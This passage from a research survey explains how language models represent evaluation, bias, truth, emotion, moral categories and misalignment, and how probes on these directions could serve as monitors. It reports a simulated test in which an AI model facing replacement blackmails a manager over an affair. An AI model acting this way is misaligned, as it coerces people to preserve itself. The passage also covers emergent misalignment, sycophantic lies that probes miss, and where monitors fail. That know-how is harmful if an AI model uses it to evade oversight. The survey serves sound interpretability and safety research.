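This score is also a position along a direction in embedding space. If skip-gram's dot products match their targets, PMI(i,j) = w(i) · c(j) + log k. The log k terms cancel because there are seven words on each side, which leaves

score(i) = w(i) · [sum of c over the positive words − sum of c over the negative words].

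The vector in brackets is the same for every word. Counting a word's associations with good and bad words is therefore equivalent to projecting that word onto an evaluation direction, as long as the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the table.

The method also fails in predictable cases. One bank review told readers to choose the bank only if they liked "a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets", but the average score of its words was positive, mostly because of "warm".

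### Evaluation in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's dimensions in the input vectors of Gemma 3 models. For each scale, such as kind–cruel, they took the differences between ten pairs of opposites, scaled each difference to length one, and averaged them. They then compared words' positions along these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with hidden states from middle layers of Llama models.

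| | Input vectors | Middle-layer hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 (1B, 12B, 27B) | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Material | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| Variance in words' positions explained by three components | 40–55% | over 70% |
| First component | Evaluation | Evaluation |

The angles between the axes also match human judgments. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with how strongly people's ratings on the two scales were related. The difference between "kind" and "cruel" therefore points partly in the same direction as other differences between good and bad, which the attribute model left open.

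Many of these cosines are only 0.1 to 0.3, but small overlaps add up, as they did for the differences in verb tense. If every pair of 28 axes had a cosine of 0.2, the first principal component would explain (0.8 + 28 × 0.2)/28 = 23% of the variance, compared with 3.6% if all the axes were perpendicular.

These results show that evaluation dominates among the contrasts that people use to describe things, but not that it is one of the strongest eigenmodes of the whole vocabulary. The researchers chose the scales, and many of them are evaluative. In word2vec trained on Wikipedia, the top components were biography, government and geography.

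Potency and activity are less clear. In Gemma, the second component separated "plain" from "spicy" and seemed to measure vibrancy more than strength. In Llama, the first three components spanned nearly the same space as those from the survey, but only evaluation matched a single component. One possible reason, from the spectral theory, is that modes of similar strength mix easily.

Potency is still present even when no single component represents it. *Emo-H2A* (2026) used the unembedding vectors of six language models to build axes for valence, arousal and dominance, which roughly correspond to evaluation, activity and potency. On 300 words not used to build the axes, the average correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 across models.

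*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that valence was also the dominant dimension of emotion vectors taken from hidden states. A linear formula recovered valence with a correlation of 0.97 and arousal with 0.87. The target scores were the model's own ratings of the emotions, so these correlations are stronger evidence that its representations match its own ratings than that they match people's.

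### Side effects of moving along one axis

If two axes overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other, just as steering toward "female" made French more likely. With a cosine of 0.3 between the axes, moving "winter" one unit toward "beautiful" also moves it 0.3 units toward "kind".

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this changes what models write. They shifted a word's input vector along one axis by 35% of the vector's length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. The shift also changed the model's answers on other axes, and these side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

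Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship when they changed hidden states in the middle layers. They made these changes only at the positions of the word itself, not at the position where the model produces its answer, so the effect had to pass through the later layers. Side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one. But the intended effects were also about ten times smaller, so the larger model seems harder to steer in general and may not separate the concepts any better.

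Whitening the vectors, as Park and colleagues do, reduces such side effects, but it also lowered the average correlation between input vectors and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the overlap between concepts is part of their meaning, so separating the axes distorts them. They also suggest that a small shared space could make it easier to audit models for several safety-relevant concepts at once.

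The same overlap makes it harder to isolate one of those concepts. An axis built from "kind" and "cruel" partly measures general approval, so a text that scores as cruel might only describe something unpleasant. Someone monitoring for cruelty would need to check that the axis separates cruel acts from other bad things, such as illness and ugly buildings.

### Association without endorsement

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used word vectors to test for human biases. Their Word Embedding Association Test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes ten tests, each with two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words ("health", "love") and unpleasant ones ("war", "death"). Each target word's score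 is its average cosine similarity to one attribute set minus its average for the other, and the test compares the scores of the two target sets. A permutation test shuffles the target words to estimate how often a difference this large would arise by chance.

Embeddings trained on large public corpora consistently reproduced known human biases, according to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). This supports the prediction that embeddings learn evaluative associations nobody intended to teach them.

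A word embedding association test does not show why the associations are in the text. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes attitudes people state openly with ones they hold without saying so. Some associations also reflect facts. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of an occupation's name correlated with the share of women working in it. A corpus could link a group with "violence" because its writers fear the group, report attacks on it, or condemn the stereotype. Pair counts would look similar in all three cases.

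### A moral direction and its critics

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction specific to right and wrong. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and encoded these with a version of the transformer BERT tuned to represent whole sentences. The first principal component of these encodings, which they call the moral direction, explained 25.6% of the variance. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants.

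All scores in this table run from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right):

| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction separates killing time from killing people, so it uses context. Its clearest failure is "eating meat". This may be because people who see nothing wrong with eating meat rarely say so, while those who object write about it at length, but the researchers do not test this explanation.

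The results also depend on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that earlier work had rated as clearly positive, neutral or clearly negative. When they used random verbs instead, the first component explained only 14.7% of the variance on average and correlated moderately or not at all with human answers. Principal component analysis finds the strongest contrast in whatever data it is given, so these results do not show that morality is a leading dimension of the model as a whole.

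*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to five languages. The method mostly failed in models that had not been tuned for sentences. For English, the correlation with human answers was −0.30 in the multilingual model XLM-R and −0.13 in an English-only model, though it reached 0.65 in a multilingual version of BERT. After tuning, the correlation was 0.86 in both XLM-R and the English-only model.

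Their tuning data consists of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. These labels clearly distinguish a statement from its opposite, a difference that word statistics represent poorly. The tuning may therefore have strengthened the moral direction rather than just revealing it, although Hämmerl and colleagues do not test this.

The scores also depended heavily on single words. "Traitors like you!" got a positive score in English, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave a positive score to the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison), perhaps because "Gift" looks like the English word. The models handled negation so badly that the researchers removed "not" and "never" from a questionnaire about moral values before using it. Even then, no model's pattern of answers matched the average pattern of people in the countries the researchers compared.

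Even a direction that matched average opinion perfectly would not show what is right. Talat and colleagues raised this objection to Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments, in 2021. As *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) summarises it, the average judgment often reflects the majority or the status quo, which does not make it correct. The objection applies at least as strongly to word statistics, which also include judgments that writers merely report. Schramowski and colleagues likewise warn that the models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

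### Why removing a direction leaves the concept

An obvious way to try to remove an unwanted association from an embedding is to delete its direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this with gender in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They took the first principal component of ten differences such as "she" minus "he", then set the coordinate along that component to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". They aimed to make words like "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", and to reduce gender associations among the neutral words.

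The method achieves the first aim by construction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that it largely fails at the second. They took neutral words that had leaned strongly toward one gender before the change and tested whether the remaining coordinates still revealed that gender.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters matches their gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
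| Classifier trained on 1,000 words predicts the gender of 4,000 others | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Three of Caliskan and colleagues' tests still found significant associations between names and stereotyped words, such as female names with family and male names with careers. A second method, which trains GloVe to put gender information in one coordinate and then removes that coordinate, did no better overall. Clustering accuracy fell to 85.6%, but the classifier still reached 96.5%.

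Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that deleting one direction leaves the similarities between most pairs of words nearly unchanged. As a made-up example of how much information this can preserve, suppose the averages of two groups of words differ by 4 standard deviations along the gender direction and by half a standard deviation along each of 20 others, such as sport, clothing and housework. If the variation within the groups is normal and independent across directions, the best classifier using all 21 directions is right 98.9% of the time. Any one of the 20 minor directions alone gives only 60%, but all 20 together still give 87% after we delete the gender direction.

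If attributes were independent, as the attribute model in its pure form assumes, deleting gender's direction would remove gender completely. The gender association survives the deletion because gender is correlated with many other attributes in text. Evaluation is probably at least as correlated with other attributes, since good and bad things differ in many other ways.

Deleting sentences fails for a different reason. Many words carry information about the same underlying variable, an effect Karkada and colleagues describe as collective. In the example of 3,000 evaluative words with an eigenvalue of 300, suppose every sentence containing two or more of 100 chosen value words is removed. The evaluation part of the deleted cells has an eigenvalue of at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the direction loses at most about 3% of its strength. If only those 100 words carried the concept, the same deletion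 would remove it entirely. Narrow concepts should therefore be easier to remove from training data than broad ones, though nobody appears to have tested this for values.

To test whether deleting a direction has removed a concept, one has to fit a new classifier to the remaining coordinates and see whether it can still recover the concept. Checking that the old coordinate is zero proves very little, because the deletion guarantees it.

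## Finding value concepts in large language models

Researchers have reported directions in large language models for truth, harm, desperation and evil, but such a "value direction" could be any of three things. Suppose a model reads a story about a man who leaves his dog in a hot car.

- Word meaning: the model represents what "cruel" means and how it differs from "careless".
- Appraisal: the model represents the man's act as cruel, even if the story never uses the word.
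- Disposition: the model itself tends to choose cruel actions, for example when it works as an assistant.

Distributional theory applies directly only to word meaning. It partly covers appraisal, because stories about dogs in hot cars share many words with other stories of neglect, but an appraisal also depends on how the words combine. The theory makes no prediction about disposition. Human text describes what cruel people do, so a model can learn to predict cruelty without being inclined to act cruelly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction for emotions, since a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character.

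### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama-2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They found a direction for truth by averaging the hidden states at the end of true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. In the two larger models, directions fitted to statements comparing numbers also classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

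They then added such directions to the hidden states while the model labelled translations as true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations moved the answers for false statements 85% of the way to those for true ones. Subtracting it moved the answers for true statements 97% of the way to those for false ones. But a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text with no factual content moved the answers 70% of the way when added and 54% when subtracted. True translations are also much more probable text than false ones, so steering alone can't show that a direction represents truth.

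Negation helps separate truth from association. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, but "Paris is not in France" is false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, AUROC was almost 1 on plain statements and almost 0 on negated ones, as it would be for a detector of association. In the middle layers, the probes separated true from false statements of both kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether probes work on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

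Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe fitted to statements that count two cities scored 0.57 on statements that count five, while a probe fitted to the harder statements scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the fitted direction almost perpendicular to the original.

We can learn from pair counts that "Paris" goes with "France", but a linear probe on averaged word vectors cannot use this to detect truth. The true sentences "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" together contain the same words as the false sentences "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". Any such probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't rank both true sentences above both false ones. A linear probe can do this only if the model has first combined the words nonlinearly.

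*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer can learn to encode truth linearly. Its artificial training sequences contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute, and the attributes are either both correct or both random. The network first memorises the correct attributes. It then learns to compare the predicted attribute with the actual one, so that they cancel in a true statement and leave a remainder in a false one.

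Layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, turns the remainder into a linear signal. As a simplified example, suppose the rest of the hidden state has length 1, and the remainder is zero in a true statement and has length 2 in a false one. After the whole state is rescaled to length 1, the rest still has length 1 in the true statement but only 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 in the false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without this step, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in their model.

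The model benefits from tracking truth if false statements cluster, because an early falsehood then helps it predict later ones. In a corpus of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody was hurt counts as false. The result shows that denials cluster, but not that false claims do. Clustering may not be necessary, since the direction also emerged when every training sequence was true, as long as the attention pattern was fixed.

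Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes these directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. Probes fitted to four of the kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, which had no post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

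A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on every one, including the lies. So a general truth direction exists in the chat model, but a researcher who fits a probe only to simple facts may not find it.

### Emotions and moral judgments

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the strongest principal components of the hidden states for emotionally neutral text.

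The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. These correlations could reflect word meaning alone, and the researchers did not find them surprising, because simple word embeddings might show the same structure.

Other results depend on context. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol. The vector for "terrified" was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, but only in later layers. The user expressed no fear and the prompts differed by a single digit, so the vector seems to reflect an appraisal of the situation.

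The vectors also affect the model's behaviour. In a simulated company, an AI assistant learned that it would soon be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Strongly subtracting "calm" often made the assistant tell the whole company about the affair instead.

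This does not show that the assistant has a lasting emotional state, because the vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current words, and the model used similar vectors for users, assistants and fictional characters. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that steering might work simply because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using five categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Directions fitted to short scenarios separated human-labelled Reddit posts in every base model, though sometimes only weakly. The directions therefore existed before post-training, but post-training changed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers in which the directions pointed the wrong way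 fell from 33% to 4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five categories became harder to separate.

Steering along the directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire nearly linearly in 68 of 70 cases. A questionnaire measures a model's stated values, which may differ from its behavior when completing a task.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked whether such directions share a moral component. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average cosine between directions for six moral categories was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. But only one of the non-moral concepts, sentiment, is evaluative, so the shared component could be general approval or emotional charge, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open. Word statistics could produce such a component, since evaluation is also the main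 dimension of the contrasts people use to describe things.

### Personas and misalignment

Persona vectors are meant to capture character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a way to extract them automatically from a description of the trait. The method averages the hidden states for responses that show the trait and subtracts the average for responses that do not. For evil, Chen and colleagues got the two sets of responses by instructing the model to be evil or kind. Researchers can monitor the vector during a conversation or subtract it to suppress the trait.

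Much of this difference could come from word statistics, because evil and kind responses use different words. The vector might also be active when a model quotes a villain. To isolate a disposition, researchers would have to compare responses that use similar words but reflect different choices.

Persona vectors are one explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Chen and colleagues reported that such training shifts models along these vectors. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

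Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. They found high cosines only when the datasets had similar formats:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
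| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but deleting the direction found in the model trained on insecure code increased it to 15.3%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal direction. Deleting random directions of the same size would help show whether the increase was related to misalignment.

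The models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model, each trained on a different harmful dataset. The same three attention heads contributed to the misalignment direction in every version, and their outputs in one version could partly replace those in another.

We cannot tell from word statistics which disposition the narrow training will strengthen, but the model's geometry before that training helps predict where the bad behaviour will spread. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 chat prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's hidden states. After training, prompts closer to that data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise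 found that hidden states from before the narrow training, even those from a base model, could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues also argue that this pattern distinguishes emergent misalignment from an evil persona. For models prompted to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 for narrow training, so the distinction does not hold for that model.

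### Confounds and how to check for them

Word statistics suggest several ways in which a probe for harm could succeed without detecting harm:

| Confound | What the probe might detect instead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Crime or war, if the harmless examples are about cooking | Pair harmful and harmless sentences on the same topic, and test on new topics |
| Word frequency | Rare words or improbable sentences | Match frequencies, and fit a second direction to likely and unlikely text |
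| Sentiment | Anything unpleasant | Include unpleasant events that nobody caused, and harmful acts in cheerful language |
| Correlated concepts | Illegality, violence or anger | Test cases that separate them, such as harm that is legal |
| Negated or quoted speech | Words for harm, even when no harm occurs or the speaker condemns it | Change only the negation, or only who is speaking |

The choice of neutral examples can greatly affect how similar concept directions appear. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their directions was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral categories. This similarity came entirely from the shared set, and giving each sentence its own matched neutral version reduced the average to 0.013.

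*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) looks for a moral direction in models that have read a history of good or bad deeds. To check whether the direction merely tracks sentiment, the paper replaces the good deeds with a pleasant but morally irrelevant history. If the direction is moral, its effect on the model's choices should be weaker after this replacement.

### A search for harm

A researcher who wants to find how OLMo-2 1B represents one person harming another can make a prediction from the model's public training text before looking at its hidden states. No published study appears to have carried out the whole search, but Reblitz-Richardson's work covers several steps.

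The researcher scores each word for harm much as Turney and Littman scored words for evaluation, but compares the word's average M* with words for harmful acts, such as "injure", to its average M* with matched words for harmless acts, such as "examine". A sentence's predicted harm score is the average of its words' scores. The researcher calculates scores for unpleasantness, illegality and violence in the same way, and uses them to predict which concepts will overlap with harm.

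The earlier calculation for evaluation also predicts how hard a value concept will be to find. If 800 of the 10,000 words concern harm and the coefficient is again 0.1, the eigenvalue for harm is 80, well below the largest noise eigenvalue of about 200. Harm should therefore not appear as its own principal component, and finding it will require labelled examples. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in a larger OLMo model. Grouping the hidden states without labels barely recovered the moral categories, but probes fitted with labels separated them from neutral text almost perfectly.

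Next, the researcher takes pairs of moral and neutral sentences and subtracts the average hidden state of the neutral sentences from that of the moral ones, which gives a candidate direction at each layer. For care and harm, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs, with the two sentences in each similar in length, structure and topic, and kept 8 pairs for testing. The researcher then repeats the subtraction on random resamples of the pairs to check how stable the direction is. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of this test, which used fitted probes, the care and harm direction was stable at 10 of 16 layers.

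High accuracy on the training sentences means little, because a probe with 2,048 weights can separate 64 sentences however we label them. The researcher should therefore compare the test accuracy with the results of many reruns of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with the labels swapped at random within the training pairs each time. Eight test pairs are too few for this comparison, because a direction unrelated to harm has a 1 in 256 chance of ranking all eight correctly, and choosing the best of 16 layers could raise that chance to about 6%.

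Comparing the direction with shuffled labels tests whether it carries information about the labels, and comparing it with the corpus prediction helps identify what kind. Suppose the count-based score ranks 75 of 100 new pairs correctly and the model's direction ranks 93 correctly. The model may have learned more than word statistics, or it may just have learned them better. A sharper test uses pairs of sentences that contain the same words, such as "She poisoned the well, not the rats" and "She poisoned the rats, not the well". The count-based score is identical for both sentences, so any success on such pairs must come from how the model combines the words.

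The researcher can also check the predicted overlaps by correlating the model's harm scores with its scores for illegality and unpleasantness on the same sentences, which avoids having to choose how to measure angles. Ying and colleagues compared truth probes using an equivalent measure, and it explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred to other datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because a probe that is nearly perfect on its own dataset gives scores that closely follow the labels.

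A researcher can test a direction on new topics by leaving whole subjects, such as medicine or school, out of the data used to fit it. Turning plain statements into stories, questions and negations tests whether the direction also works on new wording. Reblitz-Richardson's probes, fitted to plain statements, ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly when the moral sentence was a short dilemma.

Independently written examples are a stricter test. In the larger OLMo model, the care direction from one set of published scenarios had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences. This is far above chance for random vectors, but both directions used the same neutral sentences, which can make directions for unrelated concepts overlap. The result would be more convincing if the care direction from one set were closer to the other set's care direction than to its loyalty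 direction.

The last step is to add and subtract the direction while the model performs three tasks:

- choosing the best definition of "cruel", which tests word meaning
- rating how harmful a described act is, which tests appraisal
- choosing between a quick plan that hurts someone and a slower one that does not, which tests disposition.

If the ratings change but the choices do not, the direction probably represents an appraisal that the model does not use to make choices. The researcher should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length and with the direction for unpleasantness, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. If changing the unpleasantness direction has the same effect, the search has not isolated harm. Even an effect specific to the harm direction could arise because the change makes the model write as a crueller character, so the researcher should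 also check whether activity along the direction predicts the choices when nobody changes it.

### Using value directions as monitors

These directions could be used as monitors because a probe can work even if the model does not use the direction. Ying and colleagues' general truth directions detected falsehoods across all their datasets. But in a smaller model, steering along the general direction lowered the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 7%, while most directions specific to one dataset raised them slightly. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring but not for controlling behaviour.

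A probe can also detect what the final output doesn't show. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail runs, the assistant wrote a polite, carefully deniable email, but the "desperate" vector was highly active while it planned the threat. The plan was also visible in the written reasoning, so a probe would be most useful when that reasoning is missing or misleading.

Rare behaviour is harder to monitor. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 responses it catches 95 harmful ones and wrongly flags 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its warnings are false alarms. This may be acceptable if flagged responses only go to a person or a slower system for review, but not if they are automatically blocked.

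A monitor can also fail without warning when the model or the situation changes. Further training can move the directions, so developers would need to refit and retest the probe after each round. They would also need to test it on kinds of harm absent from the data used to fit it. The probes that missed sycophantic lies were nearly perfect on the facts used to fit them, so developers could not have predicted the failure from those scores.
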